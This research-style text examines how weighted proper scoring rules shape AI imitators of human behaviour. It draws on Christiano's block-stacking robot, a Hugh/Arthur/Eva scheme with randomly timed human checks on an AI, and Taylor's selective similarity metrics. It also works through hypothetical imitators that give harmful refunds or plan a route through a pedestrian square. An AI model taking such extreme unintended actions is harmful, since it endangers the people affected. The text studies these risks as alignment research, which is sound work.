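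Allen gives an equivalent form that needs only samples. It passes every number through a *chaining function* *v*, which rises steeply where the weight is high and stays flat where the weight is zero, and then computes the ordinary CRPS. If only extensions of more than a week matter, *v* replaces every number below 7 with 7. Suppose she gives three days and the predictor assigned equal chances to five days and ten. Her answer becomes 7 and the forecast becomes an even split between 7 and 10, for a loss of 0.75. A forecast split between two days and six would have a loss of 0, because both numbers also become 7. The predictor is still penalized for predicting long extensions on requests where she gives short ones, which stops it from exaggerating the chance of long extensions.

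If the weight covers a middle range, say 7 to 14 days, the score also depends on how the remaining probability is split between shorter and longer extensions, because F at 7 includes all the probability below 7 days. Holzmann and Klar prove that a weight covering everything above a threshold doesn't have this side effect. They also describe a version that weights quantile levels. If only levels above 0.9 have weight, the best forecasts are those that get the longest tenth of her extensions right, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance how many days count as long.

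For yes/no forecasts, the thresholds are probabilities, and Schervish's theorem describes each proper rule by how much emphasis it puts on each one. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) sets this emphasis to suit the forecasts' later use in causal inference. For a small error, the excess loss is about half the squared error times the emphasis at the true probability.

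### Scoring a region without inflating it

Sometimes a designer cares about only one part of a person's behaviour, such as how they refuse. An outcome weight of 1 on refusals and 0 on everything else encourages the model to forecast only refusals. In 2011 Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two proper alternatives.

The *conditional likelihood score* rescales the region's probabilities to add up to 1 before taking the logarithm. If *q*(A) is the total stated probability of a refusal, the loss is −ln(*q*ᵢ/*q*(A)) after a refusal of type *i* and 0 after a yes. Doubling the probability of every refusal no longer changes the loss. The drawback is that the loss doesn't depend on *q*(A).

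The *censored likelihood score* adds a log score for whether she refuses. After a refusal, the two parts sum to −ln *q*ᵢ, and after a yes, the loss is −ln(1 − *q*(A)). The total is the ordinary log score with all the ways of saying yes merged into one outcome.

The table shows expected losses for the person who gives a full extension 50% of the time, a shorter one 20%, a refusal with an alternative 20% and a flat refusal 10%. Each forecast lists its probabilities in the same order.

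| Forecast (%) | Outcome weight | Conditional | Censored | Ordinary log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 20, 10 (true) | 0.552 | 0.191 | 0.802 | 1.221 |
| 35, 35, 20, 10 | 0.552 | 0.191 | 0.802 | 1.287 |
| 5, 5, 60, 30 | 0.223 | 0.191 | 1.834 | 2.320 |
| 0, 0, 67, 33 | 0.191 | 0.191 | infinite | infinite |

Holzmann and Klar show that both scores are examples of a method that works with any proper rule. An outcome weight replaces the person's distribution *p* with a reweighted distribution *r*. Their first theorem reweights the forecast in the same way before scoring it. If S is the original rule, the new loss after outcome *i* is *w*ᵢS(*q*ʷ, *i*), where

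*q*ʷᵢ = *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / Σ *w*ⱼ*q*ⱼ.

The expected loss is the average weight W times the expected loss of stating *q*ʷ when the person behaves according to *r*. It is lowest when *q*ʷ = *r*, which a predictor achieves automatically by stating *p*. In the yes/no example with "no" tripled, a forecast of 70% becomes 43.75% before scoring and has an expected log loss of 1.10, while a forecast of 43.75% becomes 20.6% and has an expected log loss of 1.31.

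If S is strictly proper, a best forecast must be proportional to the true distribution wherever the weight is positive. If every weight is positive, the forecast must equal the true distribution, because both sum to 1. If some weights are zero, the score doesn't determine how much total probability a best forecast gives to the outcomes with positive weight, as with the conditional score.

The second theorem restores that total. It assumes weights between 0 and 1, and treats the forecast's average weight, α = Σ *w*ⱼ*q*ⱼ, as a stated probability for a yes/no event. In the refusal example, α is just the probability of a refusal. Let *s* be any strictly proper rule for yes/no forecasts, with *s*(α, 1) the loss if the event happens and *s*(α, 0) the loss if it doesn't. The added term is

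*w*ᵢ*s*(α, 1) + (1 − *w*ᵢ)*s*(α, 0).

The second step's score has its lowest expected value when α equals the true average weight. The first step made the forecast proportional to the truth inside the region, so once the average weights match, the constant of proportionality must be 1. If both steps use log scores, the result is the censored likelihood score. Holzmann and Klar also prove that this score gives the most powerful test of its type for comparing two forecasts on a region.

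A different yes/no rule in the second step leads to a score that Pelenis proposed in 2014. Leaving out a term that depends only on the outcome, its loss is

−*w*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ + Σ *w*ⱼ*q*ⱼ.

The first term is the improper outcome-weighted log score, and the second is a penalty equal to the average weight under the forecast. The expected loss changes with *q*ⱼ at the rate *w*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ*w*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ, which is zero when *q*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ. The penalty therefore cancels the incentive to exaggerate, even for weights above 1. When the weight on "no" is tripled, the true forecast of 70% yes has an expected loss of 2.93, compared with 3.22 for the forecast of 43.75% yes.

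Adding this penalty seems to correct the incentives with little computation when the weights apply to individual tokens. If the designer doubles the loss on numbers, the penalty is 1 plus the stated probability that the next token is a number, which takes one sum over the vocabulary. When the weights apply to whole answers, the penalty is an average over everything the predictor might write, which is harder to compute. Holzmann and Klar used the score to compare forecasts, not to train models.

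### Rescaling distances

The energy score extends the CRPS to lists of numbers. It depends on geometric distances, so stretching a dimension makes that dimension count for more. For example, if a predictor forecasts the length of an extension in days and the length of the reply in words, an error of 2 days and 100 words is a distance of 100.02, and the days contribute almost nothing. If the designer first multiplies all days by 50, in both the forecasts and the outcomes, the distance is 141 and the two errors contribute equally. Multiplying by a fixed positive number keeps different outcomes different, so the score stays strictly proper.

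*Kernel scores* generalise the energy score to other measures of similarity. Allen describes one in which similarity is 1 for identical outcomes, about 0.61 at a distance of 1 and about 0.01 at a distance of 3. The loss is half the average similarity between two draws from the forecast, minus the average similarity between a draw and the outcome. Beyond a distance of about 3, all errors count nearly the same. Rescaling a dimension therefore changes both how much it counts and how large an error in it must be before a larger one barely changes the loss.

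Even if a designer chooses no weights, the units and spread of the data make some dimensions count for more. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues simulated two quantities whose distributions had the same shape but scales of 1.5 and 3, and averaged their threshold-weighted CRPS. A given percentage error in the scale of the second quantity affected the average more than the same percentage error in the first. They developed a scaled version that treats the two about equally. Its unweighted form divides the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome by the average distance between two draws, then adds half the logarithm of the average distance between two draws. Without the logarithm, if the true distribution were a bell curve, a forecaster could lower the expected loss from 1 to nearly 0.71 by making the forecast extremely wide.

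Weighted squared error is simpler than any of these, and much weaker. For each dimension, it squares the gap between the forecast's mean and the observed number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. This is proper, but any forecast with the right means gets the lowest expected loss. In the earlier example with one day or seven, the true forecast has an expected loss of 9, and so does a forecast that she always gives four days. Weights can't fix this. Pic and colleagues note that no proper rule elicits the variance alone, though some elicit the mean and variance together. A designer who wants the spread of behaviour to count therefore has to score at least the mean and variance.

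### Learning the weights from consequences

In all these constructions, the designer chooses the weights. In *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) instead learn them from data about what happened when someone used the forecasts.

Their method starts with a set of forecasts, the observed outcomes, and the profit or loss that followed each forecast. A neural network learns a chaining function and applies it to the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS. It then rescales the result, and training adjusts the network until its output is close to the real profit or loss. The network's design keeps the chaining function strictly increasing, so it never maps two different outcomes to the same number. The researchers prove that a continuous transformation of the outcomes must give different outcomes different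 numbers to keep the score strictly proper, and that a continuous transformation of the score can only multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. Scores that are only proper allow other transformations, such as the chaining function that replaces every number below 7 with 7.

In their main test, a seafood distributor decides each month how much tuna to buy before knowing demand. It loses sales if it buys too little and pays for storage if it buys too much. The researchers measured how closely ranking the test cases by CRPS matched ranking them by actual profit, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Agreement averaged 0.15 with the ordinary CRPS and 0.73 with the learned weights. In one of the two subsets of the data, it rose from −0.22 to 0.70.

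The designer could also have worked out the weighting by hand here. The most profitable amount to buy is a quantile of the demand forecast, and which quantile depends on the selling price, purchase cost and storage cost. The profit the distributor misses is a multiple of the error score for that quantile. Learning the weights is more useful when nobody can write down how bad a mistake is, which is probably the usual case with a person's behaviour. But Shahroudi and colleagues tested only whether the learned score ranks forecasts well. They suggest training predictors on it as future work.

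### What a zero weight leaves free

A zero weight can be right for comparing forecasts. Holzmann and Klar argue that a person who cares about only one region should value a forecast that is accurate there as highly as one that is accurate everywhere. This argument doesn't apply to an imitator, which draws its actions from the whole distribution. Under the censored score, an imitator that always gives the shorter extension when it says yes scores the same as one that copies the person's mixture of extensions. If the person's wording has zero weight, the loss doesn't directly limit what the imitator writes after each decision.

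How much of the forecast a zero weight leaves undetermined depends on the scoring rule. In the weighted Brier score, the forecast is still fully determined when one category has zero weight, because the other probabilities determine the missing one. Zero weights on two categories leave the split between them undetermined. With zero weight below seven days, the threshold-weighted CRPS determines the total probability of an extension shorter than seven days but not how that probability is distributed. The conditional likelihood score doesn't determine even the total probability of the region it scores.

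A weight can also be zero because of limits in the data. Medical studies often end while some patients are still alive, so researchers know only that those patients survived past a certain date. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) treats everything beyond that date as a single outcome, and its scores are strictly proper only for the distribution that combines those outcomes. Records of a person's behaviour have the same limitation if they stop after 30 days and some of her replies take longer.

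The simplest remedy is to add a small multiple of a strictly proper score for the whole distribution. Wessel and colleagues combine the CRPS with its threshold-weighted version in this way, so every threshold gets some weight and the important ones get more. In the refusal example, adding a tenth of the ordinary log score to the censored score gives the true forecast an expected loss of 0.924, compared with 0.931 for the forecast that splits the extensions evenly. Only the true forecast is now optimal, but the difference is so small that training may need a lot of data to find it.

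## What do weights do to a predictor that cannot get everything right?

Component weights don't change the best forecast, so a predictor that can output the person's true probabilities should do so whatever weights the designer picks. Trained networks usually fall short of this, for the reasons given earlier, and some machines are physically unable to do what the person does. Some error then remains, and the weights affect how it is distributed among the components.

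### Two imperfect forecasts

A crude predictor that can state only 50% or 88% cannot match the person who says yes 70% of the time. Under the short Brier score, its excess loss is 0.040 for 50% and 0.032 for 88%. Under the log score, it is 0.082 for 50% and 0.115 for 88%. Training on the Brier score therefore produces an imitator that grants 88% of requests, while training on the log score produces one that grants 50%.

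Every strictly proper rule has its lowest expected loss at the true distribution, but the rules differ in how the loss grows as a prediction moves away from it. The choice of rule therefore matters when a predictor can't represent the true distribution, because it determines which of the available predictions has the lowest expected loss. For example, Wessel and colleagues note that training on the CRPS tends to give narrower forecasts than training on the log score.

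Weighting a component changes how quickly the expected loss rises with each kind of error, but the true probabilities still minimize it. In the earlier example with four possible answers, a weight of 10 on flat refusals gave different scores to two predictors that had tied. Training a limited predictor with that weight would favor smaller errors about flat refusals, even if that meant larger errors about extensions.

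### Long sequences

A predictor's limits do more damage when it has to act many times in a row. Suppose the person it imitates answers 100 requests a day. On 99 days out of 100 she says yes to 99% of requests, and on the remaining day she refuses everything. A predictor that sees neither the date nor her earlier answers has to give the same probability of yes for every request.

Her overall rate of yes is 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01%, which is the best fixed forecast under any strictly proper score applied to one answer at a time. But an imitator that says yes at this rate refuses about twice as many requests as she does on an ordinary day. She refuses at most one request on 74% of ordinary days, while the imitator does so on 41% of its days. A predictor that states 99% would match her ordinary days exactly and miss only the rare day of refusals, but its log loss is higher, at 10.1 per day instead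 of 9.8. With 1,000 requests a day, she would refuse about 10 on an ordinary day and the imitator about 20, so most of its days would look unlike hers.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. The paper measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between whole sequences, as in the earlier guarantee for behaviour cloning. If the best predictor the network can represent has an error of ε², training on the log score can return one whose error is about ε² times the length of the sequence, up to a ceiling, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In the worst case, the ratio between the two errors has no limit, and training learns nothing useful even though the network can represent a good predictor.

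They then reduce the ratio to roughly the length of the sequence by changing the objective to a smoothed log score and choosing among trained models with a new form of cross-validation. The smoothing requires access to the expert's probabilities, which nobody has for a person. They also prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can do substantially better. A weighted sum of token losses is such an objective, so weighting the tokens can't remove this problem, although it can change which errors build up.

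The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, keeps the ratio constant however long the sequence is, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant ratio for a simple class of language models.

In the example with 100 requests, scoring the whole day at once with the Brier score helps, because the best fixed forecast is then almost exactly 99%. But the probability of any particular day's answers shrinks quickly as the number of requests grows. With 1,000 requests, the best forecast beats a uselessly vague one by about two billionths of a point, which is far too little to train on.

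### The block-stacking robot

Sometimes the imitator can't perform the person's usual action. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person training a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs about ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way she does.

Christiano argues that for many natural meanings of "best", the robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time. For example, he says that failing every time maximises the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their behaviour, and makes them hardest to tell apart.

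To check this, let *s* be the share of attempts in which the robot stacks slowly and 1 − *s* the share in which it fails. The table compares several measures. Higher is better for the spherical reward and the chance of acting alike.

| Measure | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.475 | *s* = 0.95 | Best *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acting alike | 5% | 2.6% | 0.25% | 0 |
| Divergence of robot from person | 3.00 | infinite | infinite | 0 |
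| Log score | infinite | infinite | infinite | none |
| Spherical reward | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 to 0.95 |
| Squared distance | 1.81 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 0.475 |

His first example is right, since she and the robot act alike only when both fail. The second depends on the direction of the divergence. If we average over the robot's actions, the divergence is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because she never does, and ln 20 (about 3.00) if it always fails. The log score averages over her actions instead, and it is infinite for every *s* because the robot never stacks quickly. But if the robot stacks quickly by accident once in a million attempts, the log score is finite and is lowest when the robot fails in all its other attempts, so Christiano's conclusion holds in that case too.

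Whether the robot is hardest to tell from the person when it always fails depends on how we grade the judge. A judge who sees one attempt and guesses whose it was can be right 97.5% of the time for any *s* from 0 to 0.95. If the judge instead states a probability and receives a log score, as in the usual form of adversarial training, a robot that always fails is harder to identify than one that stacks slowly 95% of the time, because the judge's lowest possible loss is 0.10 rather than 0.03.

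The squared distance, which is the excess loss of the Brier score, is

0.95² + *s*² + (0.95 − *s*)².

The last two terms penalise the robot for stacking slowly, which she never does, and for failing more often than she does. They balance at *s* = 0.475, so the robot stacks the blocks slightly less than half the time. The Brier score is strictly proper, but here it leads the robot to behaviour that nobody would choose as a goal.

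### Making success count for more

What the designer wants is for the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which she never does. A component weight can push the robot in this direction. Suppose the designer adds *L* times the squared error in the success rate, counting slow and fast stacking equally as success. The part that depends on *s* becomes

*s*² + (1 + *L*)(0.95 − *s*)²,

which is lowest at

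*s* = 0.95(1 + *L*)/(2 + *L*).

With *L* = 8, the robot stacks the blocks 85.5% of the time. It still fails almost three times as often as she does, and even with a very large *L*, its success rate stays just below 95%. The added term would not change the behavior of a robot that could copy her exactly, because the weighted sum of proper rules is proper.

The energy score can have the same effect if the designer chooses sensible distances. If the distance between fast and slow stacking is 1, and each is at a distance *D* from failure, the best *s* is 0.95 − 0.475/*D*. With *D* = 1, all three outcomes are equally far apart and the best *s* is again 0.475. With *D* = 5, it is 0.855, the same as with *L* = 8. Either way, the designer has to tell the robot that speed matters much less than success, because her behaviour alone doesn't show it.

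Christiano considers maximisation the most obvious response. The robot could infer what she is trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could maximise a rater's judgement of how well its actions reproduce what she intended. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) takes the first approach and assumes that the learner may be unable to represent the expert's behaviour. The true reward is unknown, so the learner looks for behaviour that does well under every reward in a given class. If every reward in the class depends only on whether the blocks end up stacked, a robot that works slowly but stacks them 95% of the time gets as much reward as she does. The choice of class therefore largely determines which differences from the expert matter, as weights do in a score.

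### Meeting halfway

Maximisation brings back some of the risks that made imitation attractive, and Christiano wanted to avoid them. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he suggests that the person should perform the task in a way the machine can copy. In the robot's case, she would stack the blocks slowly, which changes the behaviour the robot has to copy rather than how its errors are weighted. The robot could then match her exactly, so every strictly proper rule would have the same best answer.

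He describes the method as a game with three players. Hugh is a person, Arthur is the AI system being trained, and Eva is a second AI system that sees their outputs and guesses which is whose. Hugh tries to be mistaken for Arthur, but he must always complete the task. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to be mistaken for Hugh. Over many rounds, Hugh learns which ways of doing the task Arthur can manage.

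If Arthur still fails at the end, Eva can tell him apart from Hugh, because Hugh always succeeds and she can recognise success. She must have divided the ways of doing the task into two groups, Arthur's and Hugh's, where neither can produce anything in the other's group. The method can therefore teach Arthur only what both of them can do in the same way. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur learns nothing about moving, though each of them can move.

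Once trained, Arthur would usually act alone. Occasionally the system would pause before carrying out his proposed action and ask Hugh, who hasn't seen it, to choose an action of his own. Eva would then guess which action was Arthur's. If she was right, she would gain a point and Arthur would lose one. If she was wrong, she would lose a point and Arthur would gain one. Because Arthur would have to choose before knowing whether a check would follow, he would have a reason to choose every action as if one would.

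Christiano lists several difficulties. Hugh has to understand Eva's judgements well enough to adjust to them, which might require her to explain them. He may also need AI assistants of his own. Training takes a lot of human labour. The result may be much weaker than either Hugh or Arthur, so developers would need another method to make it more capable.

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum discussion about using imitators to prevent dangerous AI, one participant thinks this approach might combine the disadvantages of imitation and maximisation. They also reply to the block-stacking example that a good approximation of ideal prediction would learn every human ability it could. This is a fair point if the limits come from too little data or a poor learning method, since both can improve, but not if a robot's arm is too slow.

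### Where effort goes

Another participant in that discussion asks how to make a predictor concentrate on the parts of a person that matter. The person's values and strategic reasoning might be important, while an image that reminds her of something and affects her next choice probably isn't. A predictor trained on her actions has to use resources to model both. The reply was that the predictor only needs to model her in situations she will face. But her habits of phrasing turn up in every situation, so this saves fewer resources than it seems to.

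Component weights offer one way to direct the predictor's resources. Suppose it starts with an excess loss of 8 for the person's wording and 1 for her decision, because a reply contains many words and only one decision. Each loss shrinks exponentially with the effort spent on it, where effort could mean training steps or part of the network's capacity. With *a* units spent on the wording and *b* on the decision, and a weight *w* on the decision, the total loss is

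8e^(−*a*) + *w*e^(−*b*).

Suppose there are 4 units of effort to divide. At the best split, moving a little effort from one part to the other gains nothing, which means that 8e^(−*a*) = *w*e^(−*b*). The remaining error in the wording is then *w* times the remaining error in the decision:

| Weight on decision | Effort on wording | Effort on decision | Wording error left | Decision error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
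| 1 | 3.04 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the weight by 8 divides the decision error by about 2.8 and multiplies the wording error by the same factor. The unweighted total rises from 0.77 to 1.22, so a designer who looked only at the ordinary log score would conclude that the weight made the predictor worse.

Weights have the largest effect on weak predictors. With less than about 2.1 units of effort and no extra weight, the best split puts all the effort into the wording and none into the decision. With 12 units, the errors are about 0.007 each without the extra weight, and 0.020 and 0.002 with a weight of 8. Both pairs are close to zero, as we would expect from an almost fully capable predictor.

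The exponential curves are made up, and real training doesn't divide effort this neatly. What a network learns about the person's wording may also help it predict her decisions. If the two parts used entirely separate networks with fixed training budgets, effort couldn't move between them.

### Rewarding people for learning more

A similar problem arises when people make the forecasts. A proper rule gives a forecaster a reason to report what she believes, but finding out more takes effort, and some proper rules reward this effort much better than others. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the proper rule under which making the effort raises a forecaster's expected score the most. It requires every score to lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise the designer could increase the incentive without limit by scaling up all the scores.

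Li and colleagues wanted to improve peer grading, where students review each other's work and predict the marks that staff would give on each part of a rubric. Suppose there are ten yes/no parts, either mark is equally likely on each, and careful reading has a 10% chance of revealing each correct mark. If the instructor averages ten separate scores, careful reading raises a student's expected score by 0.05. If the student can instead choose one part to be scored on after reading, the gain is 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that she has found at least one correct mark. With more parts, and a correspondingly lower chance of learning about each one, the gain from averaging shrinks towards zero, while the gain from choosing one part stays above 0.31. They prove that a simple rule of this kind always provides at least an eighth of the best possible incentive.

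*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) models a student who decides separately how much to study for each task. Each task has a value to the instructor, an amount of effort it takes the student, and a probability that studying will reveal the answer. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.1 points and the probability is 50%, the lowest scores that make studying worthwhile are 0.4 for a correct answer, 0.2 for "don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

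With many tasks, finding the best rule is computationally hard, but one of two simple rules always gets within a constant factor of it. The first adds up the separate scores and caps the total at the maximum mark. It works well when students learn enough answers for their totals to be fairly predictable. The second gives full marks to students who pass a threshold and nothing to everyone else, which works well when studying is less reliable.

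*Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025), a dissertation by a co-author of both papers, includes this work in its study of using proper scores to judge AI systems. The work doesn't carry over directly to training an imitator. A network needs no incentive to make an effort, and multiplying its whole loss by a constant doesn't change the best forecast, so only the relative weights matter. Scoring only the part that the student chooses would also leave an imitator's behaviour in every other part unconstrained. In both settings, a proper rule guarantees an honest report of what the forecaster has learned, but designers still have to decide what they want it to learn.

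### Extra weight on strong winds

Wessel and colleagues ran a careful experiment on weighting limited predictors. They studied weather forecasts, so the experiment can show how weights affect such predictors, but not how much they would help a model imitate a person.

They predicted wind speeds three days ahead at 124 weather stations in the UK, starting from the Met Office's forecasts. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on the following 15 months. The simplest of the three model types, EMOS, always forecasts a bell curve cut off at zero and sets its centre and width with simple formulas. The second uses a neural network to set the centre and width. The third uses a network that generates sample wind speeds, so its forecasts can take any shape.

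The researchers trained each type on the ordinary CRPS and then on the CRPS plus five times its threshold-weighted version for winds above 12.5 metres per second. Only about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded that speed. The table shows the average changes from adding the weight, with improvements as positive numbers. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, winds it gives a 10% chance occur about 10% of the time.

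| Model | CRPS | Weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Strong-wind calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | −0.09% | +0.12% | −13.6% | +44.8% |
| Network, bell curve | −0.11% | +0.28% | +10.2% | +48.9% |
| Network, any shape | −0.15% | +0.43% | +1.2% | +49.3% |

All three models became much better calibrated for strong winds, and their ordinary CRPS got only very slightly worse. Overall calibration got worse for EMOS and improved slightly for the two networks. This fits the idea that a more limited model has to give up more elsewhere, but three models are not much evidence for it.

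In another test, adding a direct penalty for poor calibration in strong winds improved EMOS's strong-wind calibration by 65%, but made its overall calibration 187% worse and its CRPS 4.8% worse. The 187% is relative to a small initial error, because EMOS was already well calibrated overall. In absolute terms, calibration improved more for strong winds than it worsened overall.

To see how much depended on chance, they trained each type of network 100 times from different random starting points. With the ordinary CRPS, the 100 networks of each type had nearly the same score and overall calibration but differed widely in how well calibrated they were for strong winds. The extra weight greatly reduced these differences. Similarly, two imitators could have nearly the same average log loss but treat rare requests very differently.

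### Axioms for imperfect models of people

Researchers who study human decisions often use models with only a few parameters, because they want to understand what the parameters mean. They expect these models to be wrong to some extent, so they need a score that compares imperfect predictions sensibly. d’Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, propose five requirements for data in which many people face the same choice:

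- If one prediction is closer than another to the observed share for at least one option, and no further away for any, it gets a lower loss. Closer here means moving towards the observed share without passing it.
- The same holds for expected loss and the true probabilities.
- The loss depends only on the observed shares, not on the number of participants or their order.
- If the prediction stays the same and new data are closer to it in this sense, the loss falls.
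- A prediction that matches the observed shares exactly has a loss of zero.

The log score fails the first two because its losses can be infinite. Suppose the observed shares of three options are 1%, 19% and 80%. One model predicts 0%, 20% and 80%, and another predicts 0%, 100% and 0%. Both have an infinite loss, even though the first model is far better.

The Brier score meets the first three requirements and fails the last two. If a model predicts a 60/40 split and the data match it exactly, its Brier score is 0.48. If a new group of participants splits 90/10, the same prediction scores 0.36, which looks better even though the prediction is now wrong. d'Eon and colleagues prove that every score that averages a separate loss for each observation fails the fourth requirement.

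Of the common losses they examined, only the squared distance between the predicted and observed shares meets all five. It differs from the Brier score by an amount that depends only on the data, so the two always rank models in the same order. They therefore see no problem with training on the Brier score, but recommend reporting the squared distance, which is also easier to interpret because variation between participants doesn't add to it. Calculating it requires many answers to the same question, which a record of one person's replies to different requests usually doesn't provide.

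Multiplying each category's squared gap by a fixed positive weight preserves all five properties, since each term still shrinks when the prediction gets closer. Outcome weights do not preserve all five, because they can give a distorted prediction a lower loss than one that matches the data.

For the block-stacking robot, the requirements rule out only values of *s* above 0.95, where the robot's rates of failure and slow stacking both move away from the person's. Raising *s* from 0 to 0.95 brings the failure rate closer to hers but takes the rate of slow stacking further from hers, so no value in this range is better than another on every outcome. The designer still has to decide how bad a slow success is compared with a failure, and set the weights accordingly.

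d’Eon and colleagues say that deep neural networks don't need the stronger requirements and that a proper score is enough for them, presumably because such networks can come close to the true distribution. This seems too optimistic for imitators. The wind networks had similar scores but handled rare events differently, and Rohatgi and colleagues' results show that even small limits can cause large errors over a long sequence of actions.

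## Can an imitator be scored only on chosen features of behaviour?

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed saving effort by scoring mainly the aspects of behaviour that people care about. She called such scores *selective similarity metrics* and outlined three ways to build them.

### Matching a few averages

The first method predicts only a few *moments*, which are averages of chosen features, and draws an action from a simple distribution that has those averages. In Taylor's example, a person answers a question with a number. The predictor outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution (a bell curve), and training adjusts them to give the person's actual numbers a high probability. An imitator that draws from this curve copies the mean and variance of the person's numbers but nothing else about them.

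The score here is just the log score, and the selection comes from allowing only bell curves. More generally, suppose the predictor gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to e^(θ*f*(*y*)), where *f*(*y*) is the chosen feature and θ is a number that the predictor sets. Statisticians call such a set of distributions an exponential family. If Z(θ) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the expected log loss is

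ln Z(θ) − θ × (the person's average of *f*).

The slope of this loss is the model's average of *f* minus the person's average, so the loss is lowest when the two averages match. The same holds with several features, each with its own θ. For example, the normal distribution has two features, the number and its square.

Suppose the person also handles refunds, and always writes either 0% or 100%, with equal probability. The best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. About 81% of draws from this curve are more than 10 points away from anything she writes, with 58% between 10 and 90 and 23% below −10 or above 110. An imitator that acted on these draws would match both chosen features exactly, but it would give many partial refunds, pay some customers more than they had spent, and charge others instead of refunding them.

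The designer could limit the draws to the range from 0 to 100. Only one distribution on that range has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, and it is hers, because any amount in between would reduce the spread. But if the designer scores only the mean and spreads the draws as evenly as possible, every whole number from 0 to 100 becomes equally likely, and 78% of draws are again more than 10 points from both 0 and 100. The designer's assumptions about the range and shape of the distribution determine whatever the score leaves out.

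Taylor was unsure how safe selective metrics would be. She wrote that whenever an AI does a task differently from a human, it might be acting dangerously. She hoped that a crude model of a person would at least not cause *edge instantiation*, in which a system finds an extreme action that satisfies its stated goal but nobody wanted.

The refund imitator is better evidence for her first worry than for her second. It doesn't search for extreme refunds, and it exceeds 200% only about once in 740 draws. Its errors are random, and the harm they do depends on the task. Half a refund is a nuisance, but if the same numbers set a valve that is safe only when nearly closed or nearly open, most of the imitator's choices would be dangerous.

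### Predicting a reward function

Taylor's second method is for sequences of actions. The predictor outputs a *reward function*, a formula that turns the features of each situation into a number. The imitator then runs a planner that chooses sequences at random, with higher probability for those with higher total reward. This is a variant of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour.

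*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) had already introduced a similar method for predicting taxi routes. In the model, a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that reward. This is the exponential family described above, with routes instead of numbers, so training on the log score makes the model's average for every feature match the drivers' average. Of the many distributions over routes with those averages, the method picks the most even one (the one with the highest entropy), which adds no preferences beyond those in the features.

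Researchers recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and described each route with 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the most likely route according to a model using these counts covered 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The model's average log loss was 6.85 per trip, compared with 7.91 for an earlier model that chose one road at a time. Part of the improvement in log loss may come from considering only a limited set of reasonably good routes. Still, a short list of features predicted the drivers' choices quite well.

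The model gives equal probability to routes with equal reward. Suppose three routes between two places have identical features, but drivers never take one of them because it floods. An imitator would take that route on a third of its trips.

The planner also makes edge instantiation more of a concern. Suppose drivers choose a route with one fewer turn 73% of the time, odds of about 2.7 to 1. The model multiplies the odds by about 2.7 for every turn saved. If a shortcut through a pedestrian square saves ten turns, the model favours it by about 22,000 to 1, even though no driver would take it, because the reward function has no feature for pedestrians. Taylor wanted to know whether this kind of imitation could behave dangerously in a realistic case, and missing features seem like a good place to look for one.

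Taylor and colleagues raise a different problem in their research agenda. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act to maximise some reward, but people are often irrational or badly informed. If somebody's mistakes are encoded as preferences in the reward function, a planner using it would pursue those mistakes.

### Adding a moment score to the log score

The third method keeps the log score for the whole forecast and adds a score for how well chosen moments match. Because both scores are proper, the true distribution remains the only best forecast. A predictor that can state any distribution of refunds therefore learns to assign half the probability to a 0% refund and half to a 100% refund. The moment score affects only which errors a limited predictor makes. Scoring everything the person does keeps the best forecast correct, but it also means this method saves less effort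 than the other two.

For text, a moment is an average over every reply the model might write, so the designer usually has to estimate it from samples. *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner, 2022) shows that simply putting the estimate into the loss makes the loss improper. Suppose the person apologises in 10% of her replies. The designer draws ten replies from the imitator, calculates the share that contain an apology, and squares the difference between that share and 10%. The expected loss is lowest for an imitator that apologises only 5.6% of the time, because a lower rate makes the sampled share less variable. The designer can fix this by subtracting an estimate of the share's variance from the loss, which requires at least two draws.

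### Letting a judge choose the features

In adversarial training, the weight on each feature depends on the judge, the model trained to tell the imitator's answers from the person's, so the designer doesn't have to choose any features. Any feature the judge can't detect has a weight of zero.

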